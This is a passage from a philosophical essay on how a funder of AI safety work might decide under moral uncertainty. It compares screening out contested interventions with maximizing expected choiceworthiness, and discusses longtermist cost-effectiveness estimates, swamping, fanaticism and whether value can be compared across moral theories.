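Whether real AI safety work is near this point is an empirical question. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, call neglect crucial to their argument that effects on the far future matter most. They are unsure whether that argument would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise distinguish the minimal conclusion that the standard arguments support from a more expansive one, and leave open which is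 more plausible.

### Published estimates of the stakes

Greaves and MacAskill estimate what a donation to AI safety achieves if the total view is right. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction, or worse, over the coming century. They call this highly conservative, since expert judgement tends to put the chance at 1–10%. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would cut this risk by 1% of its size, or 0.001 percentage points. Each $100 then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion.

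The value of that reduction depends on how many people would otherwise live. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴ future beings, which allows for space settlement and conscious digital minds. On this estimate, $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives. The figure falls to a million lives on their low estimate of 10¹⁸, and to 100 lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. For comparison, $100 spent on bed nets saves about 0.025 lives in the near future.

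These figures could be far too high. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such calculations usually ignore the other dangers humanity would have to survive. Bostrom once estimated that cutting extinction risk by one in 100 million would be worth at least 100 million lives, because Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives. But those lives are spread over ten million centuries, and humanity would have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long only if the risk of extinction were less than two in a million per century. Many people worried about extinction put this century's risk at 15–20%.

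Thorstad applies the same correction to a published estimate for preventing pandemics. In one of the estimate's models, a $250 billion programme would cost $18–50 per year of life saved. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, the cost rises to $7,100–20,000, because something else could soon cause extinction even if the programme prevented a pandemic. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000–100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

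Thorstad also doubts that the future population will be as large as the planet or galaxy could support. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries. Thorstad cites one projection in which only 20–30 billion more people are ever born, assuming a lasting average of 1.66 births per woman. The projection leaves out digital minds, which make up much of the population in the largest estimates.

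The table below puts these population figures into Greaves and MacAskill's calculation. The last column repeats it with a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI, because someone who expects a 20% risk from all sources is unlikely to put the risk from AI at only 0.1%.

| Lives at stake | Basis | Lives saved per $100, AI risk of 0.1% | Lives saved per $100, AI risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Main estimate, with space settlement and digital minds | 1 trillion | 100 trillion |
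| 10¹⁴ | Humanity stays on Earth for a million years | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10¹² | The same, with a 1% extinction risk each century | 1 | 100 |
| 4 × 10¹⁰ | The same, with a 20% extinction risk each century | 0.04 | 4 |
| 3 × 10¹⁰ | Birth rates stay below replacement | 0.03 | 3 |
| 8 × 10⁹ | People alive today only | 0.008 | 0.8 |

Suppose a screen excluded AI safety and left bed nets as the best option. With 4 × 10¹⁰ lives at stake and an AI risk of 0.1%, the total view would lose 0.015 of the 0.04 expected lives saved per $100, or 38%. At an AI risk of 10%, it would lose over 99%. The larger estimates also put the loss above 99%, but the percentages don't show how much these estimates differ. If moral views are compared on a common scale, an estimate of a trillion lives per $100 could make the total view dominate the overall expected value even at a very low credence. This problem is known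 as swamping.

*High risk, low reward*, a companion paper by Thorstad, calculates the value of reducing the risk in one century if the risk in every later century stays the same. Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century. The future is then worth v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth at a 20% risk. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, however high the risk is. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, and removing all of it is worth only one century.

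The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 16 centuries instead of a tenth of one. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth only 0.4 centuries, because humanity would probably not survive that long anyway. *High risk, low reward* finds little support for a short dangerous period, but it sets aside perhaps the most relevant argument for a funder of AI safety, which is that advanced AI could end the danger by managing every other risk.

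A low estimate of the stakes also requires being very confident that r is high. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that even a constant risk might be much lower than 0.1% a year. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the risk is 20% per century and gives the remaining 10% to a risk of 0.01% per century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about five more centuries at the higher risk and 10,000 centuries at the lower one. The weighted average is about 1,000 centuries, or 200 times what someone certain of the 20% risk would expect.

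All these estimates assume that future lives are good on the whole. Kruus (2025) argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we may have no idea whether they will be. Expert forecasts of politics and economics become little better than chance after about five years, but the calculations above depend on how well people's lives will go over thousands or millions of years. If good and bad futures are equally likely and equally large, the far future has an expected value of zero. Preventing extinction would then be worth only the lives of people who exist now, as on a person-affecting view. In the funder's example, that would lower A's score on the total view from 100 to about 10 and its expected total to 4.

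Even a slight reason to think a good future more likely than a bad one might restore most of the expected value at stake, depending on the size of the future. Kruus considers futures that range evenly from all lives being good to all lives being bad. If 10²⁴ lives are to come and the probability of a good future exceeds 50% by just one in ten billion, good lives outnumber bad ones by an expected 10¹⁴.

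Kruus reports that, with 10¹⁶ years of life at stake, a 50.1% chance of a good future is enough for the pandemic programme to compete with global health charities on most of the cost estimates. That chance seems too low. In the same model, it leaves a surplus of 10¹³ years of life, a thousandth of the original figure, so each estimated cost should be a thousand times higher. The chance would have to be about 81% for four of the six estimates to be roughly $100 or less.

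Not knowing whether the future will be good matters less for work that improves the future than for work that ensures there is one. Greaves and MacAskill note that if AI systems took over and settled space, there would be a huge population either way, and safety work would affect how well those beings lived. Even someone who expects the future to be bad on balance has reason to make it better. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues more generally that many interventions can shape the long-term future without reducing existential risk. If every moral view favours alignment research or something similar, the total view might lose very little from the restriction. This depends on near misses being unlikely.

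### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports

A government can spend heavily on preventing catastrophes without caring about the distant future. Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year US programme, covering pandemics, nuclear war and AI, that would cost less than $400 billion. They think it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so the programme would cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that would save 181,500 lives on average.

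American agencies put a monetary value on lowering the risk of death. At the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, $7 million per life saved, the programme's benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting this at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone justifies the programme. Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that figure and less cautious assumptions about discounting and the value of a life, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

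AI safety and governance would take up at most $10 billion of the budget. Under the cautious assumptions, this spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone. If policymakers value a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1% of national income a year on AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its income to address a roughly 0.3% risk of death.

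Shulman and Thornley go further and argue that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave enormous weight to future generations. The most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test, and the remaining measures would add little once those were in place. Refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation might be an exception, because they would save hardly anyone alive today. But if Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, that would provide $1.65 billion a year for refuges.

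If this is right, a screen that included only the total and person-affecting views would lose little expected value. It would exclude measures that burden people alive today, such as a long delay to AI, but keep most of the available reduction in risk. The funder's screen, however, also includes a suffering-focused view, and a high benefit-cost ratio does not answer that view's objection. A government that applied her screen might have to reject the whole programme and forgo a net benefit of at least $246 billion, including at least $117 billion for Americans already alive. The cost-benefit evidence therefore makes the loss on the person-affecting view look larger.

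A private funder could lose less if governments acted on the evidence. A policy that achieved 85% of the possible gain from preventing extinction would leave her with 15 of A's 100 points, and she could screen A out without losing expected value. Shulman and Thornley think governments are far from this point. They put spending on catastrophic risks from AI at under $100 million a year, though this relies on an estimate for 2020 and may be well out of date. Even if spending has grown enough for her to lose little by screening, that is true only because other funders do not screen. If they all adopted her rule, the outside money would disappear and A would again be worth 100 points on the total view.

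## Why maximizing keeps contested interventions, and when one theory takes over

By screening, the funder gives up 78% of the expected total she could have had. That should trouble her only if expected totals are a good guide to what to do. MacAskill and colleagues argue that they are, provided the theories share a scale. Their argument has three premises:

1. People should take their moral uncertainty into account when they decide how to act.
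2. A rule for doing this should consider how much is at stake on each theory, as well as how likely the theory is to be right.
3. People should combine stakes and likelihood as they do when they are unsure about facts, which means maximizing expected value.

If these premises are true, a negative score on one view counts against an intervention but doesn't rule it out. People who screen do so because they are unsure which view is right, so they already accept premise 1. They disagree with premises 2 and 3.

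### Why stakes should count

Suppose someone has 51% credence in a theory on which harming people is no worse than letting the same harm happen, and 49% in a theory on which it is far worse. She can seriously harm many people to spare another group a slightly greater harm, or she can do nothing. Doing nothing is a minor wrong on the first theory, and stepping in is a grave wrong on the second. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be reckless to step in just because the first theory is slightly more likely. If the minor wrong scores −1 and the grave wrong −100, stepping in has an expected value of −49 and doing nothing −0.51.

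They also describe a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of medicine and two dying patients: Anne, a woman, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would either save Anne but leave her with a disability, at 50 units of welfare, or restore Charlotte to full health, at 100 units. If Susan splits the vial, both survive with 49 units each. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Giving the whole vial to either patient then has an expected value of 50, while splitting it has an expected value of 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98 = 73.5. Susan knows that splitting is not the best option on either theory, yet it seems clearly the right thing for her to do.

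Screening gives the same answer as MEC here, because splitting the vial is better than letting both patients die on either theory. The two rules can give different answers when a valuable intervention is slightly harmful on a view with little credence. Suppose the funder gives 0.01 credence to a new view, on which AI systems have a right to privacy, and lowers her other credences in proportion. Work on conflict between AI systems (C) infringes this right slightly and scores −1 on the new view, while her other interventions score 0. C's expected total falls only from 10.6 to about 10.5. Screening still removes C, which leaves her with incident reporting, whose expected total is 6.8.

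This result is strange for the suffering-focused view, whose objection led the funder to exclude work to prevent extinction (A). She now also excludes the intervention that scores highest on the suffering-focused view, because of another view that she thinks is almost certainly wrong. Her choice therefore scores 2 points on the suffering-focused view instead of 30.

The new view could change her choice under MEC too, but the treaty (B) would overtake A only if A scored more than 2,200 points below it on the new view. That gap is over 20 times the whole benefit of A on the total view.

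### Why following a favourite theory fails

A simpler rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory one finds most credible. Much of its appeal is that it requires no common scale, but it doesn't account for stakes and so leads to the reckless choice in the 51% case.

The rule also depends on how people count theories. Suppose someone has 60% credence in utilitarianism, the theory that one should do whatever produces the most wellbeing, and 40% in a rival theory. She follows utilitarianism until she learns that it comes in two slightly different versions and gives 30% to each. The rival, at 40%, is now her favourite theory, even though under both versions of utilitarianism she should still do what she was doing before.

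Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, restates a possible repair, which counts two theories as one if a person is certain they will never conflict in any choice she faces. MacAskill and colleagues think this makes things worse. Suppose someone is 98% sure that benefits matter more when they go to people who are badly off, but unsure how much more. She divides that 98% equally among 98 versions of the idea, which conflict in a few rare cases. Her remaining 2% goes to utilitarianism, which becomes her favourite theory, and the rule requires her to follow it even when all 98 versions imply that she shouldn't.

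Gustafsson rejects this criticism but has given up the rule for another reason. Suppose a philosopher has 50% credence in each of two theories and is about to read a paper that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%, though she doesn't know which. She will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a one-sided option, worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other. If she follows her favourite theory, she will always take the one-sided option. Whichever theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper supports it, so her plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on each theory, compared with 4 for the safe option. Following the rule is therefore worse on both theories, and showing this doesn't require comparing values across them.

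One could instead choose the option most likely to be right. This rule avoids the problem of counting theories, but it still ignores stakes, and Gustafsson's argument also applies to it.

Screening has its own version of the counting problem. C scores 2 on the funder's person-affecting view, but that score might be the average of two equally likely versions of the view. One version scores C at 5, and the other scores it at −1 because it gives more weight to keeping AI systems under human control. C passes the screen if the funder lists a single person-affecting view but fails if she lists the two versions separately. Under MEC, the person-affecting part of C's total is 0.6 either way, because 0.3 × 2 equals 0.15 × 5 − 0.15 × 1.

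### The comparison with uncertainty about facts

MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral and factual uncertainty call for the same rule. They imagine Sophie, who is sure that she shouldn't eat any animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a factual matter, or about what makes something a person, which is a moral one. If the two kinds of doubt required different rules, it might be worth spending a lot to find out which kind she had. That seems bizarre, since the answer would bring her no closer to knowing whether chickens are persons.

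MacAskill and colleagues hold that if people should give extra weight to bad outcomes when they are unsure of the facts, as Buchak's theory of risk allows, they should do the same when they are unsure about morality. Such a rule would still take into account both people's credence in each moral view and how much is at stake according to that view.

Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, rejects the comparison and denies that uncertainty about basic moral truths affects what anyone ought to do, in any sense that matters for ethics. Some facts can't be discovered, and nobody blames people for innocently getting them wrong. Hedden argues that moral truths can be discovered in principle, and that ignorance of them is arguably no excuse. But the thousandth digit of π can be worked out too, and people who haven't done so can still bet on it sensibly. Whether their ignorance would excuse a bad bet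 is a separate question.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson objects that uncertainty about what is good for oneself doesn't seem to matter in this way. In MacAskill and colleagues' version of his example, Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows that the art is beautiful but that it won't move him. He doubts that seeing it would do him any good, but he isn't certain. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake if he walks straight home. MacAskill and colleagues reply that Bob probably has more enjoyable things to do with the time. If two routes home were equally long and only one passed beautiful buildings, it would make sense for him to take that one.

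Another worry is that a conscientious person never does what she believes is wrong, but Susan does this when she splits the vial. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a conscientious person never chooses what she believes is wrong over something she believes is right. Susan doesn't break this rule, because she doesn't know which of her other options is right.

In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli counts higher-level uncertainty among the most serious worries about the comparison. Someone unsure about morality may also be unsure about MEC, and would then need a further rule for choosing between rules. This is a real difficulty, but it doesn't support screening, because people can be just as unsure about screening.

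Weatherson also distrusts any argument that people should act as if a view were right as soon as they admit it might be. This includes arguments for giving away much of one's income, as the philosopher Peter Singer recommends. MacAskill and colleagues reply that under MEC, whether to act on a view depends on how likely it is to be right and how much is at stake. When they wrote, saving a child's life through charity cost about $3,200. They think it would be wrong to refuse to spend that much even on a one in ten chance of saving a drowning child. This suggests that at least ten times as much is at stake if Singer is right as if he is wrong, so a 10% credence in his view is enough to make giving the better choice. They are less sure about a one in a hundred chance, so a credence below 1% may not be enough.

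### Swamping in large populations

This reply works because the stakes in Singer's case are limited. If the stakes can grow without limit, one theory can outweigh the others at any credence above zero.

Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that this happens systematically when people compare populations of different sizes. They compare the total view with rivals that include person-affecting views and the average view, which ranks populations by average wellbeing. In each of the three kinds of choice they examine (adding a person, reducing extinction risk, and settling other planets), the option that is best on the total view has the highest expected value once enough lives are at stake, even if most of the other theories favour the alternative.

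For example, suppose everyone in a population of n people has a wellbeing of 10, and we could add someone with a wellbeing of 4. On the total view, adding them is always a gain of 4. On the average view, it is a loss of 6/(n + 1), which shrinks as n grows. If one point counts the same on both views, someone with 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view should add the person once the population reaches 148. Making each point on the average view count a million times as much only raises that threshold to about 148.5 million.

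Greaves and Ord also estimate whether real decisions are large enough for this to happen. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people each century, and the present generation could lower the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 if it gave up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing. On the total view, the expected gain is equivalent to 700 million lives and the sacrifice to 7 million. On a person-affecting view, only the sacrifice counts, because the example treats extinction as just the absence of later generations. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view, so the sacrifice is worthwhile for anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting view. A similar calculation for settling 100,000 planets gives a ratio of 100 million to one.

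Both estimates use a scale on which the two theories assign the same value to helping an existing person. Scales designed to give every theory equal influence make swamping much harder.

The funder's example behaves the same way. The table shows the credence she needs in the total view for A to beat C as A's score on that view rises and everything else stays the same. She splits the rest of her credence between the suffering-focused and person-affecting views in the original ratio of two to three.

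| A's score on the total view | Credence in the total view needed for A to beat C |
|---|---|
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.015% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0015% |

But the total view does not always dominate. On critical-level views, adding a person is good only if her wellbeing is above a fixed level, which the total view sets at zero. The stakes on all these views grow with the population. Greaves and Ord show that someone with credence in several of them should act as if she held a single view whose critical level is their average, weighted by credence. For example, 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with a critical level of 20 is equivalent to 50% credence in a view with a level of 4. If wellbeing in future lives fell below the average level, swamping would favour a smaller population.

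Suffering-focused views, which Greaves and Ord do not analyse, could also keep their influence as the future gets larger. If a larger future contains proportionally more suffering, A's harm on the suffering-focused view grows as fast as its benefit on the total view. Multiplying the funder's scores for A on both views by 10,000 gives A a total of 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.2 × 200,000 + 3 = 460,003. A still wins, but this depends on the ratio between the two scores. If A scored worse than −250 on the suffering-focused view for every 100 points on the total view, a larger future would strengthen the case against A.

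### Is swamping a reason to reject MEC?

Hedden uses swamping to argue that MEC is unworkable. His example is a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If average happiness is now x, total happiness would rise by 6 billion times x, while average happiness would fall by x/2. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, MEC recommends the policy to anyone less than 99.9999999916% confident that average happiness is what matters, which Hedden thinks is crazy.

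Changing the exchange rate does not solve the problem. For a given fall in average happiness, the average view will swamp the total view if the increase in population is small, and the reverse will happen if it is large. Hedden finds nothing in either theory to justify putting the switch at any particular point.

Ord, who devised this kind of example, is much less troubled by it. MacAskill and colleagues report that Greaves and Ord are inclined to accept the conclusion. Greaves and Ord are more guarded in their own paper, where they find it reasonable to reject expected value because of swamping but ask what would replace it. MacAskill and colleagues add that examples like Hedden's show at most that some pairs of theories cannot be compared, not that none can.

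### Infinite stakes

The problem is worse if a theory absolutely forbids some acts. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which saving the lives has a value of 10 and the lie has a value of −0.01. His remaining 1% credence is in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If this means that lying is infinitely bad, the lie has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, and MEC seems to imply that Doug should let the ten people die. The same would follow if his credence in absolutism were one in a trillion.

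Doug can't solve this by accepting the conclusion, because he should also have some credence in a theory on which failing to save the ten people is infinitely wrong, and then MEC can't rank his options. He also can't reasonably give absolutism zero credence, because then no evidence could ever change his mind, even though philosophers as serious as Kant have apparently held absolutist views.

MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts. There is some chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good afterlife, and decision theorists have no fully satisfactory way to handle such possibilities. The best solution for factual uncertainty will probably be the best one for moral uncertainty too.

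The book offers two further replies. Absolutist theories may rank lying as worse than letting people die without making it worse by any particular amount, in which case Doug needs a method that uses only rankings. Alternatively, Doug could be unsure how to put the theories on a common scale. He has been assuming that they agree about the value of saving a life, but they could instead agree about how bad it is to lie. On the absolutist theory, saving lives would then matter only as a tie-breaker between options with equally many lies. On utilitarianism, saving the ten people, minus the harm of the lie, would be worth 999 times as much as avoiding the lie. Doug should therefore lie if his credence in utilitarianism on this second scale is at least 1/999 of his credence in absolutism. The book puts the fraction at 1/99, which doesn't match the values it gives for the lie and the lives. It also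 concedes that the second scale seems less natural.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that ethics can simply borrow a solution from decision theory. One proposed solution caps how valuable anything can be, but the total view has no cap, since each extra happy person adds as much value as the last, and someone who is unsure about morality can't rule that view out.

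Another proposal, a form of risk aversion, is to limit how much any amount of value can affect a decision. Baker objects that this can hide important differences. Suppose one option is worth 100,000 on a theory with 49% credence, and another is worth 10,000 on a theory with 51%. If both values are close to the limit, they count almost equally, and the rule favours the second option. The decision-maker may also be unsure whether to be this cautious. If she gives some credence to ordinary MEC, the infinite stakes could return when she chooses between the two rules.

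Baker concludes that MEC looks much less plausible than rules without this problem, such as My Favourite Theory. But My Favourite Theory has serious faults of its own, so the comparison counts less against MEC.

### What swamping means for the funder's loss

Swamping does give the funder a reason to distrust very large estimates of the value lost to screening. If A scored 1,000,000 on the total view instead of 100, screening would lose 499,988 points, or 99.998% of the expected total. Almost all of the loss would come from one column of her table, so the figure would mostly reflect how she had set that column's scale.

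Her original choice does not rely on such extreme numbers. If she divided every score on the total view by six, A would still come first, though its lead over C would fall from 38.4 points to less than 0.1.

Greaves and Ord suggest a way to tell when an expected total has gone wrong. If an unarmed mugger promises an astronomical reward in return for a wallet, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth could make handing it over the best choice in expectation, which seems absurd. Yet insuring a house against fire is sensible, even though the chance of ever claiming is well under 1%. They think the mugger is a reason to modify expected value for extremely low probabilities of extremely high stakes, not to abandon it in ordinary cases. The funder gives the total view 50% credence. Greaves and Ord think that anyone who has followed the debate should give the total and critical-level views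 at least about 1%, which makes most decisions about extinction more like buying insurance.

A veto would still let a view with little credence decide everything, which is what makes swamping objectionable. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, prove that this can happen under MEC and under a rule that picks the option whose worst score on any theory is least bad. In their example, a robot at a fire has time to help in only one of two rooms. One contains a single person, and the other has a 50% chance of containing four. The robot has 99% credence in saving as many people as possible in expectation, and 1% in an absolute duty to help anyone it can see is in danger. Under both rules it goes to the single person, because the scores on the 1% theory are in the thousands.

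Under screening, a view can have the same power without such high stakes, as when a harm of one point on the privacy view removed C. If the funder worries that one view has too much influence, she could cap how much any view can contribute to the total. Giving every view a veto would give the views she finds least credible more influence over her decision.

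## Whether value can be compared across moral theories

The funder's expected totals and her expected loss from screening depend on the assumption that one point means the same on all three views. Many philosophers think nothing could justify this assumption. If they are right, it makes no sense to say that preventing extinction is worth 49 points to her and preventing AI conflict is worth 10.6.

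### What a ranking of gambles leaves open

A moral theory can rank gambles as well as certain outcomes, and its ranking of gambles gives its numbers their meaning. On the funder's suffering-focused view, work on AI conflict (C) scores 30, the treaty (B) scores 5 and preventing extinction (A) scores −20. Someone who holds this view should therefore be indifferent between the treaty and a coin toss between C and A, because 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (−20) = 5. This indifference means that the gap in value between A and B is as large as the gap between B and C.

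The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that numbers can represent any ranking of gambles that meets certain conditions of consistency. But many sets of numbers represent the same ranking equally well. If CW is one of them, so is

CW′ = a × CW + b

for any positive number a and any number b. If the funder multiplies her suffering-focused scores by 10 and adds 7, C scores 307, B 57 and A −193. The coin toss is still worth exactly as much as the treaty.

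Only the choice of a can change which option has the highest expected total. Let k be the number by which the funder multiplies every suffering-focused score, while she leaves the other two columns alone. The expected totals are then:

- A: 53 − 4k
- B: 25.5 + k
- C: 4.6 + 6k
- D (incident reporting): 6.5 + 0.4k

A comes first until k reaches 4.84, when C overtakes it. A is still better than doing nothing until k reaches 13.25. The views' rankings of gambles give her no reason to set k at 1 instead of 5 or 20.

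### Three arguments for scepticism

MacAskill and colleagues discuss three arguments against comparing theories. The first is based on hard cases, such as comparing utilitarianism with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. The two theories closely resemble each other, but it is unclear whether prioritarianism gives the badly off more weight than utilitarianism does or gives the well off less.

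Matching utilitarianism and prioritarianism on a judgement they share, such as that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, gives inconsistent exchange rates between their units. Suppose a drug would give someone nine more years of life, and prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the benefit is 25 − 16 = 9 under utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 under prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For a 64-year-old, the utilitarian benefit is still 9, but the prioritarian benefit is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones.

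The second argument is that even natural comparisons can lead to swamping, as in Hedden's case of average and total happiness. The third, the arbitrary-unit argument, applies to every pair of theories. If a theory's values consist only of its ranking of gambles, and that ranking doesn't fix a unit, then nothing could make a gap in value on one theory larger than a gap on another.

Makins's *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* distinguishes two problems with comparing value across moral theories. Some theories differ so much about what makes an act choiceworthy that they may not be measuring the same thing. Others share a conception of choiceworthiness but have no common unit for it. The funder mainly faces the second problem, since all three of her views are about people's wellbeing.

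MacAskill and colleagues answer the first argument by saying that other comparisons seem easy. For example, killing animals is a much more serious wrong if they have the same rights as humans than if they don't. People also understand the remark that James considers extramarital sex a minor wrong while Jane considers it an abomination. A sceptic could say that the remark only describes where each of them ranks it among other wrongs, but then it would be hard to explain why someone who doubts that animals have rights might still sensibly avoid factory-farmed chicken, because that decision depends on how serious the wrong might be.

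Their reply to the swamping argument uses an example from physics. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists did the calculations, this possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but nobody would have inferred that destroying the planet was less bad than it seemed. Swamping may be a reason to doubt that people should always maximize expected value, but it doesn't show that the stakes can't be compared.

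Critics of the arbitrary-unit argument object that it would make even the easy comparisons between moral theories meaningless. This is a good reason to look for something in a moral theory besides its ranking of options. But it won't persuade a sceptic who is willing to give up the easy comparisons too, unless someone can explain what makes them true.

### Theories that share a principle

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, suggests that theories can get a common unit from principles they share. For example, Clara is certain that pleasure is good but unsure whether beauty is also good in itself. On one of her theories only pleasure counts, and on the other a unit of beauty is worth as much as a unit of pleasure. Because she is certain about the value of pleasure, she can use it to measure value on both theories. If her credence in the pleasure-only theory is p, an option's expected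 value is the pleasure it produces plus (1 − p) times the beauty.

This works only if Clara thinks pleasure has the same value on both theories. She might accept the first theory because she thinks value is an objective feature of the world, and the second because she thinks value is whatever people happen to care about. She would then have no clear reason to treat a unit of pleasure as equally important on both.

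Tarsney applies the same approach to absolute prohibitions. Suppose two theories forbid different kinds of killing, but both apply a prohibition only when an act is more than 50% likely to violate it. Someone unsure which theory is right can apply the same 50% threshold to the combined probability that an act is a certain kind of killing and that this kind is wrong.

The total and person-affecting views disagree about creating new people but agree about benefits to people who exist or will exist anyway. These benefits can therefore set a common scale, as they did in Greaves and Ord's estimates. The funder's table fits this scale if 10 of A's 100 points on the total view are benefits to people who will exist anyway and the other 90 come from additional people. The treaty leaves people who will exist anyway 15 points worse off but gains 75 points from additional people, for a total of 60.

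This is the easiest of the funder's comparisons to justify, but her choice doesn't depend on it. A has the highest score on both views, so it would stay first even if she multiplied or divided every person-affecting score by a thousand. She most needs to know how the suffering-focused view compares with the other two.

Tarsney discusses a similar case in which Simone is unsure whether to accept utilitarianism or a theory that gives people below some threshold of wellbeing twice as much weight as people above it. It isn't obvious whether the second theory gives the badly off more weight than utilitarianism does or gives everyone else less. The reasons for the theory may settle this. If deprivation is bad beyond the unhappiness it causes, the badly off count for more than they do on utilitarianism. If people who have enough can no longer demand that others care equally about their wellbeing,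 the well off count for less. Even without such a reason, Simone can roughly compare the theories, since the second gives the badly off between one and two times as much weight as utilitarianism does.

### Agreement about suffering or about happiness

The same ambiguity affects the funder. Suppose her suffering-focused view gives suffering w times as much weight as happiness, while the total view weighs them equally. The suffering-focused view might agree with the total view about how bad suffering is but give less weight to happiness, or agree about how good happiness is but give more weight to suffering.

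We can calculate k by assuming that work on AI conflict does good only by preventing suffering, so its 8 points on the total view all come from the suffering it prevents. If both views place the same value on preventing a given amount of suffering, the work should also score 8 on the suffering-focused view. Its score in the table is 30, so k is 8/30, or about 0.27. If the views instead place the same value on a given amount of happiness, the work should score 8w on the suffering-focused view, and k is about 0.27w.

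With w = 100, the lower end of Gloor's rough estimate for downside-focused views, the results are:

| What the views agree about | k | Expected total of A | Expected total of C | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | 0.27 | 51.9 | 6.2 | A |
| Happiness | 26.7 | −53.7 | 164.6 | C |

Preventing extinction fits this interpretation too. If it adds about 106.4 points of happiness and 6.4 of suffering, it scores 100 on the total view. If happiness counts for a hundredth as much, it scores −5.3, which is 0.27 times the −20 in the table.

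If the two views agree about suffering, the funder loses 87% of what A offers by screening, compared with the 78% calculated earlier. Incident reporting, with a total of 6.6, narrowly replaces C as the best option that passes the screen. If the views agree about happiness, she loses nothing by screening, because both rules select C.

The choice between these comparisons matters only if suffering has a high enough priority. If w is below about 18, A ranks first under either comparison. If w is above about 50 and the views agree about happiness, A is worse than doing nothing. But if happiness has no value on the suffering-focused view, the two views can agree only about suffering, so k is 0.27. A view on which only suffering matters could therefore have much less influence on the funder's choice than one on which happiness matters a little. If C also creates some happiness, both values of k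 are lower.

MacAskill and colleagues have a more general objection to comparing theories through shared values. Imagine three theories that each value two of pleasure, knowledge and beauty. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge. On the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty. On the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each good has the same value on every theory that counts it, the first two theories together imply that a unit of beauty is worth one unit of pleasure, which contradicts the third.

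In a fuller version of the account, Tarsney replies that a person needs some explanation for why a good's value would change from one theory to another. MacAskill and colleagues think this begs the question, because sceptics deny that anyone needs beliefs about how values compare across theories. The objection is less damaging to Tarsney's modest claim that some theories can be compared. The total and person-affecting views don't create a circle like this, and they clearly share a principle.

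### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues argue that choiceworthiness is a real property of options, whose amounts do not depend on any particular theory. They start with someone who believes her friends and family matter more than strangers, then decides everyone matters equally. She might conclude that special relationships don't add any value, so her family matters less than she thought. Or she might conclude that she should treat everyone as family, so strangers matter more. She would rank every gamble the same way in both cases, but more is at stake in the second. They call the second theory an amplified version of the first.

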